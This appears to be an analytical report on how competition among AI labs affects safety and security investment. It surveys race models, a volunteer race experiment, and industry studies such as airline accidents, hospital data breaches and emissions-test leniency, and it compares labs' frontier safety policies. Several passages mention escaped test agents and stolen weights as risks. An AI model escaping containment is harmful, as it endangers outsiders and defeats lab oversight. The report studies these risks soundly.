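*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) does include competition, though mainly among a lab's customers. One upstream provider trains a model and charges several downstream firms for access, and those firms build competing products on it. Tsoy's example is travel agencies with AI chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

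The provider first decides how much to invest in making the model safer, then bargains separately with each firm over the access fee. Each firm can invest in further safety training for its own version before it decides how much to sell. Investing in safety here means collecting or generating training data and using it to reduce mistakes. Tsoy notes that the resulting cost formula is mathematically identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's.

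Competition generally makes the downstream firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency that makes fewer costly mistakes can expand its sales, partly by taking them from other agencies. It counts the sales it takes as a gain, although they add nothing to the industry's total. With two firms, moderately similar products and the simplest version of the error formula, the firms' safety level in Tsoy's equations is about 15 per cent above the level that is best for industry profit.

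Competition also reduces profits, so each safety improvement is worth less to the firm that pays for it, and total investment in safety can fall. Adding firms to a small market may reduce that investment. In a large market, another firm can increase it because the provider gains one more customer for a safer model.

The provider may invest too little to maximize either industry profit or overall market welfare. It pays the whole cost of improving the model but recovers only part of the benefit through fees. The firms would collectively gain by paying it to invest more, but each negotiates alone. In Tsoy's economic model, shifting existing liability from the firms to the provider would not change investment, because the provider would charge more. New liability for harm that nobody currently pays for could increase investment if safety training can prevent much of that harm.

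Frontier labs most resemble the upstream provider in Tsoy's model. In a short extension with several providers, competition among them lowers access fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. The extension assumes that customers find it hard to switch providers and that there is no special reward for being first.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, which limits how far the results apply to lab security. The model covers fairly small errors that become less frequent as a company adds training data. They happen often enough for firms to learn what they cost, and the firms bear that cost themselves. Stolen weights and escaped agents are rarer and potentially far more damaging. Many of the victims would not be customers of the lab or of any firm that uses its model, so their losses would not affect the access fee. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also omits direct harm to consumers, so even more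 safety than the level that maximizes industry profit may still be too little for the public.

Competition may thus improve the protections that paying customers notice, such as the security of their own data, without doing anything for the weights.

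## Economic models of labs racing each other

The Gordon–Loeb model describes a company deciding alone. A race model adds rivals that face the same choice at the same time, and a reward that goes mostly to whoever finishes first. Each lab divides its effort between speed and safety, and the best division depends on what it expects the others to do. Economists then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab could do better by changing only its own. The labs in these models usually know the odds of disaster and never make mistakes, so any shortfall in safety comes from their incentives rather than ignorance or error.

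### The original model

Later papers on AI races regularly start from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

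A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. If all n teams choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth se to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

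s = μ / (en)

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1. With e and μ both equal to 1, two teams would choose a safety level of 50 per cent and five teams 20 per cent, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

A higher μ makes the race safer because differences in skill then matter more than the speed a team gains by skipping precautions. Lower enmity also helps, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. By the same logic, a lab would be most tempted to drop a security measure when doing so saves a lot of time relative to the gaps in skill between labs.

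### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

A simpler race, invented here for illustration, makes the pressure easier to see. Each lab spends a share x of its budget on speed and the rest on safety. Its chance of winning equals its share of all the labs' spending on speed. If it wins, its model is safe with probability 1 − x. A lab earns 1 if it wins with a safe model and 0 otherwise.

If the other labs together spend S on speed, a lab's expected prize is

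(x / (x + S)) × (1 − x)

Raising x increases the first factor and reduces the second. The product is highest where S(1 − x) = x(x + S). With n equal labs, S is (n − 1)x, and the condition becomes

x = (n − 1) / (2n − 1)

If two labs were racing, each would put 33 per cent of its budget into speed. That share would rise to 40 per cent with three labs and 44 per cent with five. In each case, the chance of the winner's model being unsafe is the same percentage. A lab with no rivals would spend almost nothing on speed, because it would win regardless.

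The labs would all gain from a truce. Two labs that each spend 33 per cent on speed can each expect one third of the prize on average. If both cut that spending to almost nothing, each would still win half the time, and the winner's model would nearly always be safe, so each could expect almost half the prize. But either lab could then win nearly every race by spending slightly more than the other, so someone would need to enforce the truce.

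Now suppose one of two labs has four times the other's budget. If the poorer lab puts a share x into speed and the richer lab a share y, the two conditions are

4y(1 − x) = x(x + 4y) and x(1 − y) = y(x + 4y)

In the solution, the chance of disaster is about 41 per cent if the poorer lab wins and 23 per cent if the richer one does. The poorer lab wins only about 30 per cent of the races but causes about 43 per cent of the disasters. The overall chance of disaster is about 29 per cent, slightly less than with two equal labs.

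These figures depend heavily on three assumptions:

- **How strongly speed affects the result.** If the chance of winning depended on the square of each lab's spending, two equal labs would put 50 per cent into speed instead of 33 per cent.
- **What a disaster costs.** If every disaster also cost each lab as much as the prize is worth, whoever caused it, two equal labs would put only 20 per cent into speed.
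- **What money buys.** Safety here depends on the share of the budget a lab devotes to it. Because some security has a fixed cost, the poorer lab could in practice be further behind than its 41 per cent suggests.

### Whether more labs make a race more dangerous

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. When the same industry resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and the chance of catastrophe once somebody reaches AGI rises.

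They also find that a firm expects to gain from reaching AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical market size. Above that size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also reduce the conditional risk when there are fewer firms than the critical size, because firms spend part of the extra resources on safety, but above that size it increases the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the conditional risk if only a few labs were competing.

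Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. Each player in the model chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in a later contest for a prize, but if any player goes past an unknown limit, everybody suffers a catastrophe.

The danger depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. A more cautious player gives up strength without making the world safer, so all the players loosen their restrictions to the same level. The player that values winning most sets that level, because it would be the first to abandon a stricter one. Maximum recklessness is also always an equilibrium, since a player whose rivals are all reckless gains nothing from caution.

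In one model, adding players beyond two makes the best equilibrium safer, provided that no player values winning more than avoiding catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds the more familiar pattern, in which more players increase the risk. The table shows the chance of disaster in each model for one choice of inputs. The models define risk differently, so only the direction of change down each column is meaningful.

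| Number of labs | Budget illustration | Armstrong and colleagues (e = 1, μ = 1, no information) | Gan | Polborn (winning worth a tenth of what a catastrophe costs, very decisive contest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% | 42% |
| 3 | 40% | 67% | 75% | 39% |
| 5 | 44% | 80% | 81% | 32% |

The models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about when a lab's recklessness does harm. In the budget illustration, cutting safety does harm only if the lab wins. A lab with more rivals wins less often, so the expected harm from cutting safety shrinks. In Polborn's model, all the players use their technology, so the most reckless one endangers everybody even if it loses. The expected harm from recklessness therefore stays almost the same as players are added, but the benefit shrinks because a small advantage is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

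The better assumption depends on the danger. If only the first lab to build a certain system could cause the disaster, more labs would mean more risk. Neither version describes the escape of a test agent well, because that can happen at any lab, including one that is far behind, but most of the damage would be local and would not give every other lab a reason for restraint.

Armstrong and colleagues found an exception in their model, where adding teams can lower the chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, their formula gives a 3 per cent chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five.

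### Safety rules without a speed limit

Gan's model covers three labs from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among research on stronger models, safety research and serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. Otherwise they compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

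In Gan's model, a lab accepts another month of delay only if it sufficiently reduces cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of risk added up over the whole period. If one rule set the same research share for every lab, the labs would jointly accept a month of delay that reduced cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving their profits later. A racing lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, which raises the requirement to 0.75 points. The chance of losing the prize adds another 7.5 points, so a racing lab rejects any month of delay that reduces cumulative hazard by less than about 8.3 points.

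Gan calculated what would happen if every lab had to devote more computing power to safety. Labs would finish in 69 months, compared with 18 when racing, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 5.8 per cent.

| Share of computing power for safety | Research share when labs race | Catastrophe probability when labs race | Catastrophe probability under a common research limit |
|---|---|---|---|
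| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share helps, but the labs respond by racing faster. Gan concludes that audits of safety effort leave the incentive to speed up almost unchanged, and applies this to the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which does not limit speed.

The model probably exaggerates this response. At a 25 per cent safety share, the racing labs put all their remaining computing power into research and serve no customers, because revenue from customers does not count in the model. A real lab has to pay for its chips, so it would probably speed up less.

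The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research, and set the strength of competition in the model to produce that result. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce an assumed speed, and what a common limit would then achieve, but it can't show that competition is what makes labs fast. If racing carried a 25 per cent risk, the common limit would lower it to 3.8 per cent. If the racing period were shorter than about 13 months, no level of competition would produce the assumed behaviour.

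Gan also calculates what happens if one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule. Its rivals reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a reduction about 27 per cent as large as the same limit would bring if it bound every lab. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a more hopeful result, in which rivals slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too only if the prize is large compared with what every lab keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

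Security rules complicate Gan's distinction between safety effort and speed. Working under SL5 would slow researchers down, so a binding security standard at that level would be partly a speed limit, unlike an audit that only checked whether a lab had multi-factor login.

### Whether a greater danger slows the race

It seems natural that labs would hold back if a disaster looked bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they may not. Two players can each deploy a powerful AI first. Deployment costs I, the system is safe with probability π and then worth V, and an unsafe system costs both players D. If the loser of the race gets nothing, the payoffs are:

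- for the player that deploys first, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the player that waits, −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better than waiting whenever V is greater than I/π, no matter how large D is.

For example, suppose I is 10 and π is 80 per cent. A player would deploy first once the system's value, V, exceeded 12.5. If a disaster costs 100, deployment is worth its risk only when V exceeds 37.5. If a disaster costs 200, that threshold rises to 62.5, but the players still deploy at 12.5. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as the potential disaster gets worse.

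Concern about safety can even speed up deployment. If a player believes that its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75 per cent chance, it has an extra reason to deploy first. With a disaster cost of 100, its threshold for deploying drops from 12.5 to 6.25.

Tan concludes that "warning shots", or disasters too small to end the race, will not slow it, because the winner still takes everything. This conclusion is stronger than the formula supports. The players could learn from a small disaster that their systems are less safe than they thought. If π dropped from 80 to 50 per cent, the threshold for deploying would rise from 12.5 to 20. A disaster could also lead to new liability laws, and Tan finds that making the player that causes the harm privately liable can remove the suicide region.

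The cancellation also requires both players to suffer equally. A lab that loses its weights to a thief, or pays damages after its agent breaks into another company, suffers a loss its rivals do not. Such security failures should deter a lab more than the shared catastrophes Tan had in mind.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite result. In their model, two firms continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits is possible only when the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle.

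The firms always race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing at full speed forever is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can advance only as fast as safety does without government enforcement. In between, both outcomes are possible, and each firm's best choice depends on how it expects the other to react. In one example, safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and a firm's profit rises at a rate of 2 with its own capability and falls at a rate of 1 with its rival's. Of the two outcomes, only racing is possible if the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5, and racing is no longer an equilibrium if the rate is above 1.

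In Tan's model, players assume that a rival will go ahead whatever they do, so waiting makes nobody safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can slow down, see whether the other does the same, and start racing again if it doesn't. Fear of disaster has some effect there because one firm's restraint can change what the other does. The claim about competition therefore depends heavily on whether labs can observe each other.

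### What labs know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities. With two teams, e at 1 and μ at 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. It is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if both capabilities are public. In the public case, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. A leader that knows a rival is close behind takes more risks than one that has to guess the size of its lead.

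In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) traced much of this result to the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. In their model, luck also affects who wins. Teams that learn they are close together still cut corners on safety, but those that learn they are far apart compete less. As luck matters more, the second effect outweighs the first, and public knowledge of capabilities usually makes the race safer than private knowledge does.

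Fudenberg and Koh give a different reason to favour openness. In an extension of their model, a firm's new capability stays hidden for a fixed time before the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly breaks an informal truce can therefore build a lead before its rival notices and responds. When the danger is moderate, the truce can survive only if this delay is below a certain length. When the danger is very high, the truce survives any delay, and when the danger is low, no truce lasts even if the delay is short.

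The two approaches are compatible. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, so they can learn only how tempting it is to gamble. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, so they can make their restraint depend on what they see.

The security measures that protect a lab's algorithmic insights also make it harder for rivals to tell how advanced its internal models are. A lab with excellent secrecy could therefore be safer from thieves but less able to reassure its competitors. An inspector that both sides trust might confirm how capable a model is without revealing how the lab built it.

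### Safety as a single quantity

These models treat safety as a single quantity, such as a share of the budget, a number of months or a degree of restraint. It mostly stands for work that makes the finished AI model behave well. None of the economic models has a separate quantity for protecting weights, guarding insights or containing test agents.

These models also tend to assume that safety always slows a lab down, so they are a poor explanation for why a lab with plenty of cash would skip a measure that mainly costs money.

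The players in these models also calculate perfectly, and real managers do not. Experiments with human players test whether people behave as the equations predict. Even if people do, a model can show only that competition could produce weak safeguards under the conditions it assumes.

### How theft changes a race

A lead that somebody can steal is worth less than a secure one. In the budget illustration with two equal labs, suppose the loser has a chance t of stealing the winner's model and taking the whole prize. Each lab's best share for speed becomes

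x = (1 − 2t) / (3 − 4t)

With no theft this is 33 per cent, as before, and it falls to 25 per cent when t is 25 per cent. When t is 50 per cent, finishing first has no advantage, so the labs stop giving anything up for speed. Poor security therefore makes this particular race slower and safer.

In a related result, Gan finds that labs that publish all their findings immediately slow down to the pace of the common rule, because none of them can get ahead. This result applies poorly to theft, because a thief usually gets the findings late, takes only some of them and does not share its own. The thief may also be a foreign rival, a case Gan leaves out.

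Theft can also make a race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities and e set to 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 50 per cent. If a theft cuts the advantage to 0.2, the safety level drops to 20 per cent. A thief that could not have built a frontier model itself also becomes another competitor, and in Polborn's model a single reckless newcomer could lower everyone's standards.

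Competition also affects how willing a lab is to protect its lead. Suppose a lab has a 10 per cent chance of losing the whole value of its lead to an outside thief, and a security measure would cut that chance to 4 per cent but slow the lab's work by 10 per cent. The table uses the budget illustration and holds the labs' spending shares fixed.

| Lab considering the measure | Chance of winning and keeping the lead without it | With it | Worth adopting? |
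|---|---|---|---|
| One of two equal labs | 45.0% | 45.5% | Yes |
| One of three equal labs | 30.0% | 29.8% | No |
| Richer of two labs, with four times the budget | 62.6% | 64.5% | Yes |
| Poorer of the same two labs | 27.4% | 27.2% | No |

With a third competitor, the lab rejects a measure it would otherwise want, although the differences are small and other numbers would change the threshold. If the measure cost only money, extra rivals would still make it less worthwhile, but only because each lab would expect a smaller prize to protect.

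The richer lab can accept the delay because it would probably still win. The poorer lab would lose a larger share of its chance of winning, so it does better by staying fast and accepting the higher risk of theft. If real labs reason this way, trailing labs should be the first to skip security measures that slow research.

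## A race experiment and data from other industries

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid volunteers to play an online race like those in the economic models, to test how real people behave.

### The rules of the race

Each volunteer played a company competing against an anonymous rival for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round, so neither player knew which round would be the last. A race under these rules lasts nine rounds on average.

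The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Players also earned points each round. They got 1 each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6.

Players who chose Unsafe development risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Only winners and tied players could suffer one. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A winner in the 60 per cent group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

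The table applies these rules to a race of exactly nine rounds and gives the points that a player could expect to take home.

| How the two players behave | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| The player chooses Unsafe once, the rival never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| The player always chooses Safe, the rival always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

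The slightest lead wins the whole prize, so choosing Unsafe just once against a careful rival earns a very high payoff even at the highest risk. In the 60 and 90 per cent groups, two players who race all the way end up much worse off than two careful players, but in the 10 per cent group they end up no worse off.

### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards. On average, these players chose Unsafe 58 per cent of the time.

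The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected players to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but the average share of Unsafe choices was 56.4 per cent at the higher risk and 55.8 per cent at the lower. They also expected a player's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to affect how often that player chose Unsafe, but they found no significant link.

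The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing how the first players behaved. Its members chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, which suggests that people respond to a large enough difference in risk. However, 69 per cent of this group were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent of the other two groups. The difference in behaviour is no longer statistically significant once the regressions control for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

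The findings about competition come from an exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns they had not predicted. Such patterns are weaker evidence, because anyone who checks for enough of them will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern is that players copied each other. If a player were equally likely to choose Safe or Unsafe after a round in which both had chosen Safe, the main regressions would put the chance of an Unsafe choice at about 65 per cent had the rival chosen Unsafe instead. The preregistered type of regression, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gives an effect less than half as large and just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

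The evidence that falling behind makes players reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the two fullest regressions, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but the result is significant only in the version that includes each player's first-round choice (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). It also applies only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates have the opposite sign, so those who were further behind were, if anything, less likely to choose it again.

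Race winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, but the rules guarantee this. Both players play the same number of rounds, so a player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival. Real labs can also fall behind because they have fewer chips or weaker researchers, but the experiment does not include such differences.

### What a short game can show about companies

Players in the game had to pass a comprehension test, and the screen showed them their own risk in every round, yet many took large risks with their own earnings. Ignorance is therefore unlikely to explain their behaviour, though it might explain a manager's choice of a weak safeguard.

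The experiment cannot show how much of the recklessness came from competition, because every player had a rival. To measure that, the researchers would have needed a second group that played alone with the same choice between a fast and a careful option. Unsafe development also paid more in every round whatever the rival did, so a player could prefer it without caring about the race.

The game differs from a lab in other ways, which could make a lab more or less careful than the players. The players were anonymous and met once, whereas a company has a reputation to lose and employees who may object. But a company also has far more to win than the game's £2 prize. The setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an escaped test agent can hurt strangers, which gives a lab less reason to be careful.

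The tendency to copy a rival could also keep both sides safe. In a simulation based on the same game, Fernández Domingos and Han gave players four simple strategies. When the maximum risk was 90 per cent, the only equilibrium was for everyone to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move. This only works if players can see what their rival did, as they could in the experiment. Labs can see when a competitor releases a model but rarely how it guards its weights.

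### Profit and airline accidents

Economists have studied real companies in industries where safety failures leave a public record. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) the year before. Her model controlled for flight length, airline experience, foreign routes, Alaskan conditions and changes in the industry over time.

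In Rose's data, a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. At the average rate of the early 1980s, that would mean a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate is imprecise, but the link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, so it is unlikely that the pattern merely reflects good managers running airlines that are both safe and profitable.

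The link seems to come mainly from the smaller airlines. Among them, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents, which are hazardous events that don't become accidents. At the largest airlines, profit had no clear connection with accidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that federal safety inspectors leave them less freedom to cut back.

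Competition can cause low profit, but the two are different. A more direct test of competition came after 1978, when the US government deregulated airlines and let them compete more freely, while keeping its safety rules. Rose found no rise in accident risk afterwards. Her study therefore supports the idea that companies short of money spend less on safety, but does not support the idea that more competition makes an industry less safe when somebody enforces a minimum standard.

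Later research also complicates the link with profit. Madsen, a researcher at BYU, a university in Utah, studied 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. The university reported that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 per cent by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, its chance of an accident was 7 per cent lower. One possible reason is that managers are most tempted to cut corners when a small saving would decide whether they meet the goal.

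### Hospitals and stolen data

In *Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?*, Gaynor, Hydari and Telang (2012) studied information security at US hospitals. They counted about 200 reported data breaches between 2006 and 2011 and compared 381 local markets using a standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of the hospitals' percentage market shares. A single hospital with no competitor scores 10,000, and five equal hospitals score 2,000.

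Each additional 100 points of market concentration was associated with about 5 per cent fewer breaches. At that rate, a market with four equal hospitals would have roughly a quarter fewer breaches than one with five. The comparison controlled for the number of hospital beds, the size and age of the population, local incomes, and how long state law had required hospitals to disclose breaches.

Gaynor and colleagues suggest that patients can judge a hospital's rooms and, to some extent, its treatment, but can't see how well it protects their records. A hospital that has to compete for patients may therefore move money from data security to things patients notice. Research on advertising fits this account. *Understanding the Relationship Between Data Breaches and Hospital Advertising Expenditures* (*Am J Manag Care*, 2019) links a breach to 64 per cent higher annual advertising spending, possibly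 because hospitals want to repair their image and keep their patients. It doesn't follow that hospitals took this money from their security budgets.

The breach study has two weaknesses. It compares different places over the same period, so an unmeasured difference between big cities and small towns could explain some of the result. The main figures also count breaches across a whole local market, and a market with more separate hospitals would probably report more breaches even if every hospital were equally secure.

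### Emissions tests

Many governments license private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. Drivers want to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage a driver chooses. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete by charging less.

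Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the share of cars that passed by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, from an average of 93 per cent. This amounts to passing about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise fail. The effect is tiny, but several details suggest that garages were cheating to keep customers:

- Failing a car made its owner 11 per cent less likely to come back the next year.
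- Facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
- Competition had an effect on cars built before 2001, whose tests are easier to manipulate, and almost none on newer cars.
- Garages in their first year responded to nearby competitors about four times as strongly as established ones.

Ignorance or error would not produce this pattern, because a garage that didn't know how to test properly would make mistakes whether or not it had competitors.

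*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger effect in Chile, using more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. The Chilean government decides how many inspection companies may operate in each area, and it increased the number in 13 areas, so the researchers could follow the same cars and companies before and after a competitor arrived.

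After a competitor entered, a car's chance of passing the full inspection at an existing company rose by nearly 10 percentage points. For the emissions part alone, the pass rate rose from about 90 to 95 per cent, so companies failed half as many polluting cars. Pass rates began to climb at least six months before the newcomer opened, perhaps because existing companies wanted a reputation for leniency.

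Fine-particle pollution near these areas rose by about 20 per cent. Growth in the number of cars may explain some of that increase, because the government mostly added companies where that number was rising. More lenient safety checks had no detectable effect on traffic accidents. The researchers suggest one possible explanation, which is that drivers still learned about faulty brakes and dealt with them because a crash would hurt them too.

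Barahona and colleagues also explain why the effect in New York was so small. Most of the damage in Chile came when a monopoly gained its first competitor, and further competitors added little. Garages in New York already had many competitors. Two companies that both tested honestly would have shared the same customers without risking their licences, so they had good reason to follow the rules together, but they failed to do so, much like the labs in a race model that would all gain from a truce.

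### Where competition improves quality

Competition often makes companies better at things that customers can see and want. Bennett and colleagues cite research showing that car dealers and supermarkets keep more goods in stock when they have more competitors. Among car dealers, each new competitor up to the eighth raised the level of service. But other studies they cite found that factories and some retailers held less stock under competition.

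The Chilean inspections also became 26 per cent quicker after a competitor arrived. The researchers couldn't tell whether drivers were getting better service or less careful inspections, and found no improvement in other aspects of service, such as cleanliness and signs.

Car dealers and emissions testers both responded to the incentive to give customers what they wanted. The incentive benefits the public when customers want the safeguard and can recognise a good one, but harms the public when the safeguard protects somebody else or customers can't tell whether it is there. Enforced rules can limit the harm, which may be why airline safety held up after 1978.

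### Which industry is most like a frontier lab

The table compares these industries with a lab's protection of its weights and its containment of test agents. The entries are rough judgements.

| Safeguard | Can customers see it? | Who bears the harm if it fails? | How much does arriving first pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline safety | Partly: crashes are public, maintenance is not | The airline, its passengers and its crew | Little |
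| Hospital data security | Hardly at all | Mostly patients | Little |
| Emissions tests | They see the result, and want a lenient one | Everyone who breathes the air | Little |
| Weight security and containment at a lab | Hardly at all | The lab and outsiders | Possibly a great deal |

Hospitals are the closest match to AI labs, because a lab's customers can't see its defences either, but do notice the speed, price and ability of its models. But it is harder to separate competition from other causes in the hospital study than in the Chilean one.

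Emissions testing resembles AI security more closely in who gets hurt, because strangers bear most of the harm. But drivers want a lenient test, while nobody buys access to an AI model hoping that the lab's containment is weak, so the large effect in Chile probably overstates how directly customers would push a lab toward weak security. Airlines are the least similar, since the passengers, crews and insurers who would suffer from a crash all have strong reasons to watch for danger. They may still be a useful guide to how a company behaves when it runs short of money.

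None of these industries has anything like a race. A hospital that spends less on security saves money but does not reach a decisive goal before its neighbours, so the field data are of little use for judging safeguards whose main drawback is delay. In the experiment, the prize for finishing first made up 100 of the 118 points that two careful players could earn between them in nine rounds. Competition could affect labs' safeguards more than it affected hospitals if labs expect the winner to take most of the market, but the hospital figures may be a better guide if several labs can prosper side by side.

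The Chilean results also affect how to interpret comparisons among today's labs. Several companies already compete at the frontier. If the jump from one competitor to two matters most in AI as well, adding or removing a lab would now change little. Competition could then have made the industry less secure even if a researcher found no link between the closeness of a lab's rivals and the strength of its security.

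## What labs promised on security, and when they changed it

A frontier safety policy is a lab's published statement of which safeguards it will apply at each level of model capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all used theirs to explain how a rival's conduct could change which safeguards they apply. In doing so, they have come close to stating how much security they would give up if a rival did the same.

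METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, eleven of which had promised to protect their model weights. These promises were voluntary at first. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. But OpenAI and Anthropic wrote separate documents to meet such laws, which leaves them freer to change their main policies.

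Outsiders can read a lab's policy to see what managers were willing to commit to in writing, and compare its numbered, dated versions to see what changed and when. They can't tell from the policy whether the lab's defences work.

### The current commitments

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates from February 2026, and Anthropic had amended it three times by the end of May. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a year older, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. In the table, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) refers to the safeguards Anthropic introduced for its strongest models in May 2025.

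| Lab | What triggers the commitment | What the lab promises | Attackers it covers | Who decides and who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons; higher thresholds for novel weapons and automated research | ASL-3 protections or better; at the top threshold, also experimental security projects and full logs of AI development | Most outside thieves, but not states that target it specifically, or sophisticated insiders | The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer decide; the board and a separate trust oversee them; outsiders review some reports |
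| OpenAI | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattack or AI self-improvement | Layered defences, strict access limits, constant monitoring, outside audits; at "Critical" ability, no further development until it has specified a stronger standard | External and internal adversaries, with no stated level of skill | The chief executive or a delegate decides, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them |
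| Google DeepMind | Ability to assist severe attacks or manipulation; substantial acceleration of AI progress; full automation of AI research | As recommendations: SL2 with extra measures; SL3; SL4 | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups at the first threshold; leading state agencies only at SL4 | Internal bodies that Google does not name |

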